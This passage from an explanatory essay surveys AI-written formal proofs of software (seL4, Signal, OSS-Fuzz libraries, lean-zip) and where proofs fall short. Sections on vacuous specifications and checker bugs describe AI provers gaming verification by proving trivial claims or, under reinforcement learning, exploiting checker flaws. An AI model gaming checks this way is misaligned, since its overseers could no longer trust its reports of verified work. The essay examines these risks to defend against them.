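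DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but lists vulnerabilities that remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because the researchers had poorly modelled how quickly it slowed down. Other weaknesses were in communications, which the programme had largely excluded, or arose because people misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed.

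We can't tell from the trials how much of the improvement came from proof. The researchers also separated the components and made the quadcopter check who was sending it commands, which would have helped an unverified aircraft too. And six weeks of work by a human team is a weaker test than an AI search would be in 2026. Still, none of the kinds of weakness Draper lists involves an attacker breaking a property that the researchers had correctly stated and proved.

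## What AI has formally verified so far

Premise 7 is that AI can write proofs at falling cost. The best evidence comes from two projects in autumn 2026. Anthropic used Claude to prove that parts of 123 existing open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the chat app Signal. Each project took weeks, whereas proving the small seL4 kernel by hand took about 20 person-years. But Anthropic proved only a narrow property, and the DeepMind team spent most of its effort on specifications.

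### Guessing against a proof checker

AI systems write proofs largely by trial and error. The model reads the code and the statement to prove, then proposes a whole proof or just the next step. The proof assistant either accepts the proposal or reports the goal it could not prove, and the model uses that report to make a better guess.

Suppose a model has to find the loop invariant for the picture viewer, and first guesses 0 ≤ i ≤ 256. To keep every write inside the buffer, i must be at most 255 whenever i ≠ n. The proof of this fails because the guess allows i to be 256 while n is 40. The guess doesn't relate i to n, so the model next tries 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The same proof fails, because n could be 4,000 and i could then exceed 255. The model then combines its two guesses into 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 256, and all five of the viewer's conditions hold.

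The wrong guesses used a little computing time, and nobody had to read them. To use invented figures, if each proof attempt costs 50 cents and one in a hundred succeeds, a valid proof costs $50 on average. If one in a hundred reported flaws were real, and each report took six hours to judge, maintainers would spend an average of 600 hours for each real flaw.

A model can complete long proofs more easily when the proof assistant checks each step separately, because it can keep the steps that pass and retry only the ones that fail. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then needs about two attempts per step, or 200 in all. If it had to write the whole proof correctly at once, it would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

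Researchers led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst worked with Google to build Baldur, an early system of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024), the team trained a language model on mathematical papers and then on Isabelle proofs. When Isabelle rejected a proof, Baldur gave the model the faulty proof and information about the error. Baldur and another tool, Thor, together proved nearly 66% of the theorems in the team's tests.

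Proof checkers can also help train AI, because they can grade practice proofs without human help. Metz writes that AI systems learn to write better Lean code through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. But Metz says training AI to verify software is much harder than training it to do mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first specify how it should behave.

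Computers can check a proof quickly even when it is far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A model that makes millions of attempts might hit a bug in the checker by chance, but programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and they are unlikely to all share the same bug.

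An AI's wrong guesses at a proof do little harm only if it can't change what it has to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) explains this for curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptographic library whose proofs an AI agent wrote with the verification tool Verus. If people set the specifications and the agent writes only the proofs, it must prove exactly the claims it is given. If it also writes specifications, it can end up proving a trivial claim. The checker would accept the proof, and a person would have to notice that it was worthless.

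Repeated failure can also take up human time, because someone may have to work out whether the code, the specification or the model is at fault.

### Single theorems from seL4

The simplest way to test an AI prover is to give it theorems that people have already stated and proved. He et al. did this with seL4. Their system searches for a proof one step at a time, with a language model suggesting each step. Isabelle's tools repair some of the rejected suggestions and finish the easier goals. The system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems it was tested on. PROMISE, a system by Ahn et al., reuses parts of earlier proofs that had similar intermediate goals. It beat older methods on seL4 by up to 26 percentage points.

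These results don't mean that AI could have done three-quarters of the work on seL4, because the kernel's developers had already found the 150 or so invariants and divided the proof into theorems small enough to prove. The models may also have seen parts of the published proof in training. And a kernel with a fifth of its theorems unproved has no complete proof of correctness, since later theorems rely on earlier ones.

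In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) also tested whether a model could write specifications. They gave Claude Code CLEVER, a set of small, separate programming problems. By the researchers' standard, it wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of them, but only 81.3% also passed CLEVER's stricter automatic test, which compares a specification with a reference version. The two standards therefore gave different results for about one problem in six. Such disagreements are likely to be harder to settle for a large program, which has no reference version to compare with.

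### Code written for proof

To verify a whole program, the model must also invent intermediate theorems, much as the picture viewer's proof needed an invariant. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, includes a contract that keeps a Merkle tree. This data structure condenses a long list of records into one short value, the root, so that any change to the records changes the root. One of the contract's 79 specifications is that two trees with the same records must have the same root.

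OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved all 79 specifications, both when it was given the code and when it also had to write the code. When it wrote the code, its proof had 6,052 lines and included 99 helper theorems of its own. These helpers made up more than half the text, and the longest was 262 lines. Most of the specifications then needed only a short proof that applied one of the helpers.

So a model can now do some of the planning that the seL4 test left to people. But people had already worked out what to prove, because the contract was a translation of one that the company ConsenSys had written in the verification language Dafny. The proof was the largest in the *Vero* collection, but it was only about 3% as long as the 2009 proof of seL4.

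Microsoft is doing similar work on code it intends to ship. It is adding new algorithms written in Rust to its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where engineers and AI agents prove that the code is safe and correctly implements the published standard. Microsoft Research's *How Rust, Lean, Aeneas, and AI agents are helping scale formal verification* announced the first proofs. They cover SHA-3, which computes a short fingerprint of a file or message, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and should resist attacks by quantum computers.

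Cryptography suits this approach because a standard already describes what the code should compute. Proof is also more valuable here than for simpler code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that real implementations look little like the clean algorithm in the standard, because programmers use bit manipulation and processor-specific instructions to make them fast. A mistake might affect so few inputs that tests would almost certainly miss it.

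The SymCrypt proofs are about Rust source code, so users still have to trust Aeneas's translation and the Rust compiler. Anthropic's researchers found several dozen flaws in the compiler.

Larger programs may also be harder for tools like Aeneas, which generate the conditions that a proof must establish, such as the five for the viewer. According to a June presentation (Lean, 2026), this approach had not yet scaled in either Rocq or Lean. The two big projects that autumn used those proof assistants, so it must have been possible to overcome the difficulty.

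### No crashes in 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced results from their work on 123 finished libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The libraries' developers had not written them with proof in mind.

Libraries on OSS-Fuzz come with entry points, small programs that feed generated data into the library. An entry point for the picture viewer would take a string of bytes and open it as a picture file. If the viewer opens a billion such files without crashing, this shows only that those files are harmless. Anthropic turned the same test into a specification that the program must exit normally for *every* input under 64 MB. There are about 2⁵¹²˙⁰⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, far too many to try.

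According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally, and Rocq's proof checker accepted the proofs. Exiting normally means exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Anthropic emphasises that the proofs cover compiled code, the instructions a processor runs. If the compiler had introduced a memory error, the proof would have failed.

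Reusing the fuzz tests saved a great deal of work, because they already defined how to exercise each library, and Anthropic didn't need a description of everything the 123 libraries were supposed to do. But the resulting property is much weaker than functional correctness. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it, unless an assertion checked for that mistake.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof. The proofs weren't necessarily four times as difficult, because compiled code takes many more steps than source code to do the same thing, and a model has little reason to keep its proofs short.

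The attempt also exposed flaws. RBC-Ukraine, citing Interesting Engineering, reports hundreds of hidden bugs, including these:

- In a decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory, much as the −1 does in the picture viewer.
- An image decoder failed only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers favour small files because they can try more of them.
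- One program could read outside the permitted range after a particular sequence of file operations.
- libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error allowed a program to bypass a restriction on loading files.

Claude repaired the bugs it found and formally verified the repaired versions. Until a library's maintainer releases the repair, the proof covers only Anthropic's copy. The project has therefore added bug reports to maintainers' review queues, which formal verification was supposed to make unnecessary. But each maintainer has to deal with those flaws only once if the proof is kept up to date for later versions.

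The guarantee also applies only to the libraries as Anthropic compiled them for RISC-V, a family of processors whose fairly simple instruction set probably made them easier to model. Most phones use Arm processors and most servers use x86, so the proofs don't cover the compiled code they run. Fixing a mistake in the source code will usually fix it on every processor, but a compiler could still introduce one when compiling for a processor other than RISC-V.

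Each program also ran as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. A photo app that opens several pictures at once could still fail if two threads changed the same data. A program may also call library functions that no entry point reaches.

Anthropic also published specifications for entry points that Claude couldn't prove, so 239 counts only successes and doesn't measure the success rate. It has released proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with components that users have to trust, and invited others to check them.

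### The code that encrypts Signal messages

Google DeepMind chose a much richer property to prove about a single library, libsignal, which Signal uses to encrypt messages. Apps such as WhatsApp use the same protocol. DeepMind did the work with a system called AlphaProof Code and presented it on 10 November 2026.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol: PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during the conversation. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the agents proved confidentiality, authentication, and properties that limit the damage from stolen keys. For example, a thief who copies the keys from someone's phone should not be able to read earlier messages, and should lose access to later ones once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

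People and models first translated these goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon also wrote definitions of how Arm processors and Linux programs behave, then about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect that mathematics to the compiled code, instruction by instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

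Both parts are necessary because a secure design can have a faulty implementation. For example, if the program failed to delete Monday's key, someone who stole it on Tuesday could read Monday's messages, even though the protocol is designed to prevent this. DeepMind's researchers say that real vulnerabilities often occur where the code doesn't match the design.

The 6.5 million lines of proof are only useful if about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine, are correct. The checker saves people from reading the proof, which has 250 lines for each trusted line. But an expert who reviewed 100 trusted lines an hour would still need six and a half weeks to get through them all. seL4's specification was less than a fifth as long.

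The agents also audited the finished work and flagged 1% of it for people to examine. If that means 1% of all the Lean, it would be about 65,000 lines. The researchers say they put most of their effort into specifications, and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

To test the specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which could just mean that the agents gave up. The proofs also show that the specifications weren't so weak that any program would satisfy them. But the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers already knew about both.

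The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal that they verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. That isn't surprising for code that experts have studied closely. Signal's developers had already verified some parts, which helped DeepMind finish sooner.

The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions are correct and secure. If one of them were faulty or someone broke the mathematics behind it, the guarantees that rely on it would no longer hold. The proof also doesn't cover the whole Signal app. A tampered app could copy messages before encrypting them, and an intruder with continued access to the phone can keep reading them. DeepMind verified a Linux build of the library with a small amount of supporting code, and a phone may run a different build.

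### Human time and computing costs

DeepMind's four weeks on the Signal proof are calendar time, but the twenty years that Tom's Hardware cites for seL4 in comparison are person-years, shared among a team. If ten people worked on it full-time, the Signal proof would have taken about nine person-months. That would still be a remarkable improvement, though much smaller than the comparison suggests.

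| Project | Property | Size of proof | Time | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009, by hand | C code matches its specification | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years | About $3.1 million, including writing the kernel | Compiler, hardware and start-up code |
| AlphaProof Code | Signal's keys and messages stay protected, even after some thefts of keys | 6.5 million lines | Four weeks | Google has not disclosed it | 26,000 trusted lines and the low-level cryptography |
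| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points never crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million lines | A few weeks | – | RISC-V and Linux models, one thread, fixed memory |
| *Vero*'s contract | 79 specifications of a Merkle tree contract | 6,052 lines | – | – | The specifications describe what users want |
| SymCrypt | SHA-3 and ML-KEM code is safe and follows the standards | – | – | – | Aeneas's translation and the Rust compiler |

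Smaller projects give a better idea of how much human time AI saves. Move is a programming language for blockchains, and its borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. According to Lean's presentation, verifying the checker with AI took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without it. At 21 working days a month, that is roughly four to five times faster.

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, gives a similar estimate in *finding bugs that frontier models miss*. In July 2025, its engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fees. They now think agents could do more than 95% of that proof and cut the time to less than a week. Both comparisons depend on guesses about work that nobody did. The Category Labs proof was also about a model of the system, so someone would still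 have to show that the code matches the model.

We would expect a four- to fivefold reduction in human time if AI writes the proofs but people still write the specifications. Suppose specifications take 20% of a project's human time and proofs take the other 80%. If AI did all the proving, the project would need a fifth as much human time, and a better prover couldn't reduce it further.

Anthropic's fuzz tests avoided most of this work because the specifications were nearly ready-made. Translating an existing proof avoids it too. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how a team used parallel coding agents to move the verified compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. CompCert had taken about six person-years to build, but the agents had a finished proof to follow. Even so, AI could greatly reduce the work of keeping an old proof usable as tools change.

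Computing can also be expensive. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Its first attempts failed, and the work took about six billion output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that would be $150,000. The cost of a mathematical proof is only a rough guide to the cost of verifying software, but a volunteer project couldn't pay that much. It would be a modest expense for a company, at about 5% of what it cost to build and prove seL4.

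Later projects should cost less because they can reuse more of the earlier work. DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs, so the next team to verify code for Arm processors may not have to describe the processor again. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to lower the cost of verifying critical components.

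## What a proof can miss

A checked proof can rule out a whole class of flaws (premise 6), but only if everything in its trusted base is correct. The proof about the picture viewer's comment buffer also doesn't cover the rest of the viewer. Researchers have found flaws in the unproved parts of verified programs, in specifications, and in the tools that run the checks.

### A verified library and a 156-byte file

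zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a vast number of programs include it. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with very little guidance. According to Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the AI first wrote a readable version and ran zlib's existing tests on it, then proved theorems about it. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, is that

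decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level. In other words, anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the original back. The size limit is a by-product of how the AI built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

The theorem covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy the equation.

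In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on lean-zip using hostile files. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past zlib vulnerabilities.

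After 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they had found two flaws that an attacker could trigger with a 156-byte ZIP archive.

A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip's archive parser passed this size, unchecked, to Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. The runtime adds 24 bytes to each memory request to hold its own records. If the archive gives the size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible 64-bit number, the sum is too big to store and wraps round to 23. The runtime then sets aside about 23 bytes and reads the file into them as though there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. This overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and Lean's developers had a fix awaiting approval when the post appeared.

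The other flaw appeared when an archive's stated size was false but slightly smaller, at several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` tool avoids this by comparing the stated size with the size of the actual file. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive parser.

Both flaws were outside the proved code. But the proof was only part of the reason that code held up, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The original zlib is written in C, which lacks that protection. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* include a fix for an overflow, reported by the verification company Theorem, that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

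Developers can also close gaps like these. A fix to the runtime protects every Lean program that adopts it, and someone could write a specification for the archive parser. Until then, an attacker who can't break the proved code can still crash the program with a bad archive.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Nine years earlier, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in a larger search, described in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for instance by keeping copies of the same data.

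| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A script reported success after the proving software had crashed |
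| The verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate | 0 | – |

The connecting code was only a few hundred lines long, but the proofs depended on assumptions about it. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its code sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the first by including a line break, and the server would carry out both.

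One of the eleven bugs appeared in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified function. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would crash while listing the entries the first was missing. The function called itself once for each entry and ran out of memory. The proof did not rule out this crash because it was about a mathematical function, which can call itself any number of times.

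For comparison, the researchers looked at a year of bug reports from four mature systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the mature systems have many more features and users. Still, protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and eight months of deliberate searching found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

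IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs in its connecting layer. That suggests proving more of the program would help, but testing the parts outside the proof takes less work. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the proved code. The lean-zip experiment suggests that an AI agent can now do much of this testing over a weekend.

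### Specifications that wrong programs can meet

One of the two specification bugs was in a sample photo-sharing program for Chapar. Once a post said "Uploaded", the program was supposed to check that the photo existed. Instead, right after confirming that the post said "Uploaded", it checked that the post wasn't empty, so the check could never fail.

A postcondition can be just as empty. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and call its result *r*. Here are four possible postconditions, with a wrong program that would satisfy each when the list is 5, 3, 7:

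| Postcondition | Wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| *r* = *r* | Any program at all |
| *r* ≥ 0 | One that always returns 0 |
| *r* is at least as large as every number in the list | One that always returns 1,000 |
| *r* is at least as large as every number in the list, and is in the list | None |

The first is trivially true, so we learn nothing by proving it. Such a statement can be harder to spot in a real program. For the picture viewer, "every byte in the comment is between 0 and 255" is always true because a byte can't hold any other value, even though it sounds like a safety rule.

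The second postcondition comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which describes three ways AI-written "verified" code can fail. The verifier may reject the proof. The verifier may accept the proof even though the program has no postconditions, or has postconditions with no connection to the separate specification. Or the postconditions may use the specification, but the specification may not describe what the user asked for.

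To measure the gap between the first two, the researchers rebuilt another team's system, in which a model writes programs in the verification language Dafny. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that used a definition from the specification. For most of the accepted programs, Dafny had proved, for example, that the program would finish, but not that its answer would be right.

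This is less damning than it sounds because the original system's instructions gave the model an example with no postcondition, and the model followed it. A postcondition can also be good without referring to a separate specification. The finding is mainly a caution for anyone who reads that an AI system produced "99% verified" code.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postconditions don't use the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% failed on another. Some of those failures may have come from translating the programs into Rust or from mistakes in the tests. More worrying, on the second set, only 41% of the programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests also passed a stricter check of their specifications, which included running each postcondition on wrong answers to see whether it rejected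 them. A correct program with a weak specification does no harm at first, but the proof won't catch a mistake that someone introduces later.

An impossible precondition makes a proof equally worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim applied only to a case that never arises, and Lean could prove it. The equivalent for the viewer would be a precondition that *n* is both below 0 and above 256.

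*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common bad specifications are in 13,716 AI-written programs with contracts for Verus, a verification tool for Rust. The researchers checked whether the contracts that Verus accepted were empty, whether they gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether they matched a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The true share of good contracts could be higher, because a failed attempt to prove that two contracts match doesn't show that they differ. The researchers also picked out 61 of the 762 reference contracts for review and found probable defects in 36.

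A model is particularly likely to write a wrong specification if it works from faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on incorrect programs. When a specification wrongly allowed the program's mistake, it was usually because the mistake had misled the model, not because the specification was too weak. For GPT-5.5, this explained 82% of such cases. For example, if the viewer had no check on *n*, a model might conclude that comments can be any length.

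A specification can also describe a different program from the one people run. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used distributed database. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the appendix to a well-known paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which benefits if customers distrust do-it-yourself proofs, but these results come from other researchers.

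Careful users face this problem too. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, which produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a given reply. They proved properties of its protocol in Lean. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. Someone has to check the Lean statements by hand.

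### Breaking the program on purpose

One way to test a specification is to deliberately add a bug to the program and see whether the proof fails. If someone deletes the viewer's check on *n* and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover the overflow. DeepMind did this with Signal by reintroducing two old bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never promised to prevent duplicates, and they added a comment to make this clear. Either way, a programmer relying on IronFleet could easily have expected that protection, and without it a program could make a serious mistake, such as sending a bank transfer twice.

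The researchers also built a tool to make such changes automatically. It disables random pieces of a program and reruns the verifier. In tests on three of IronFleet's functions, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third to find a change that removed the protection against duplicates but still passed. An AI agent could probably choose more promising changes. But a person may have to look at each change that passes, since some will be harmless, such as a missing line in a log file. This is also triage, but the project can do it at its own pace and before attackers see the program.

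An easier test is to check contracts against sample inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues used this test to reject 23.6% of the contracts that Verus had accepted, but they could prove only 63.2% of the contracts that passed equivalent to the reference. In one example, a program had to return the shortest list from a collection. Its contract required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it allowed the answer [9].

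De Moura suggests avoiding the problem by using a slow, simple program as the specification. To find the largest number in a list, for example, the simple program could sort the list and take the last item. The AI would write a faster version and prove that both always give the same answer. This works well for calculations and file formats. It is less useful for deciding who may approve a payment, because the simple version would contain the same judgement.

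### Could a checker accept a false proof?

If a bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false, such as 0 = 1, the checker can accept a proof of any statement, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. People seldom stumble on such bugs, but developers train AI provers by rewarding any proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in a presentation by de Moura, warns that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

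Fonseca and colleagues found a failure of this kind in IronFleet's tools. A script ran Dafny but read only the first message in its report. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny reported the crash in a later message, so the script approved any program, even one that asserted something false. The danger was real because IronFleet's developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries that made it crash. In another case, interrupting the verifier on Linux or macOS made it report no errors.

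The developers fixed both bugs, neither of which was in the part of the software that checks proofs. A second proof checker wouldn't have helped if the same script had misread its output too. A better safeguard is to give the whole system a program known to be wrong and confirm that it fails verification. Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in their tests.

Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times, so independent checkers are useful for important proofs. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. With these precautions, an invalid proof is probably a smaller danger than a valid proof of the wrong statement, which every checker would correctly accept.

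### Timing, hardware and users

A program that checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake always gives the right answer, so it is functionally correct. But it takes slightly longer for each correct letter before the first mistake. An attacker who can measure these differences can work out the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

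A proof can rule out this leak if the specification mentions it. De Moura describes the usual requirement, constant-time execution, under which the secret must not affect which path the program takes or which memory addresses it reads. Researchers can prove this in much the same way they proved confidentiality for seL4.

A proof's description of the processor may leave out ways that the processor can leak information. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, take advantage of how processors guess which instructions will come next and start running them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the guess can leave traces that reveal a secret. A proof that assumes instructions run strictly in order would miss this kind of leak.

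Hardware can also fail. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis warns that proofs don't protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. If a fault in the viewer's memory flipped one bit of *n* after the check, *n* could change from 40 to 296. The loop would then write 40 bytes past the end of the buffer, even though every step of the proof was correct.

Proofs about the compiled program, like Anthropic's and DeepMind's, remove the need to trust the compiler. Keles points out that one description of the processor can then work for programs in many languages. A proof about the whole compiled lean-zip program would have had to cover Lean's runtime, so it should have exposed the overflow there.

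As recently as July 2026, at least one experienced programmer could not do this. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove, with help from several AI models, that processor instructions did the same thing as functions written in Lean. The attempt worked only for tiny functions. The two companies' proofs that autumn show that the obstacle could be overcome. But such proofs don't cover timing or faulty chips unless the description of the processor includes them.

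A proof about Signal's code cannot stop users from making mistakes such as unlocking a phone for a thief, and better specifications would do little about stolen passwords.

### Who reviews the specifications?

As proofs take less time and money, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. ImperialViolet describes writing a decompressor for another format, Zstandard, which required reading one section of its standard about six times to understand it. Several AI models could then prove a detailed theorem about a table the decompressor builds, in about 20 minutes and for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

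June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4's proofs, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. The results from Dafny and Verus support this warning. Developers who trust a flawed specification might stop testing the code that most needs it.

Keles also points out that when verified programs were rare, other experts reviewed them, built on them and found their mistakes. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software in the world tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. The number of experts has certainly not grown a thousandfold.

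AI could do some of the reviewing. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), researchers had the model GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 specifications that it had written itself, then compared its verdicts with the results of tests:

| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 310 | 26 |
| Failed the tests | 49 | 142 |

Before this review, 36% of the specifications were wrong, compared with 14% of those the model accepted. That is a useful improvement, but a project with 100 accepted specifications would still have about 14 wrong ones and no indication of which they were. A newer model, or one that hadn't written the specifications, might do better.

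Wilson's company, Antithesis, also says that specifications are rarely complete. It sells testing, so it would gain if customers agreed, but its view fits the cases of lean-zip and the three distributed systems, where testing found flaws that the proofs had not covered.

Still, reviewing specifications should be easier to keep up with than reviewing findings. Some properties, such as memory safety, are the same for every program, so people can review one specification and apply it widely, much as Anthropic did with its 239 entry points.

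Someone who knows the project has to review rules about payments, permissions or private data. Often that will be the maintainer who is already behind on vulnerability reports. But the amount of work depends on how often the project changes its rules, not on how many people are searching its code. If a project adds two features a month and each specification takes ten hours to review, the reviews take 20 hours a month.

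For some software, reviewers may not be able to agree on a specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because there are guidelines for designing a good seat but no formula. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling a whole program "formally verified". For lean-zip, that would mean saying that compression followed by decompression is proved to return the original data, but that the archive parser and the runtime, where its two flaws were found, are unproved.

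## Which software to prove, who pays, and what protects the rest

A proof covers one version of a program, and most programs keep changing. Formal verification can be a lasting answer only if someone updates each proof as needed with each release, at a cost that leaves money for proving other software.

### Keeping a proof valid

The picture viewer's loop copies n bytes into a 256-byte buffer, and its proof depends on the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 256. Suppose three programmers each make one change.

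One programmer adds an error message for rejected files. The message doesn't affect any of the proof's conditions, so the old proof still works. Another enlarges the buffer to 512 bytes and allows comments of that length. The program is still safe, but someone has to replace 256 with 512 in the invariant before the proof will pass. The last programmer tries to speed up the loop by copying two bytes at a time, and the proof fails because the change introduces a bug. If n is 41, i goes from 40 to 42, never equals n, and the loop runs off the end of the buffer.

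The verifier reports a failure for both the larger buffer and the faster loop. A person or an AI agent then has to work out whether the proof or the program needs repair. For seL4, updating the proof after a one-day change took less than a week. If a project made 50 such changes a year and each needed four days of proof work, a specialist would spend 200 working days a year on the proof.

AI bug reports can add to this work. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, now issues updates more often because attackers can probably find the same bugs as AI-assisted researchers, according to OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026). If a verified program also issued updates more often, its proof would have to pass again for each release.

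A proof can also fail when nobody has touched the code. SPARK's solvers search for proofs using rules of thumb and stop after a time limit. A new version of a solver may search differently, making many conditions easier to prove and some harder. If the solver runs out of time on a condition, the tool reports it as unproved, even though it is still true.

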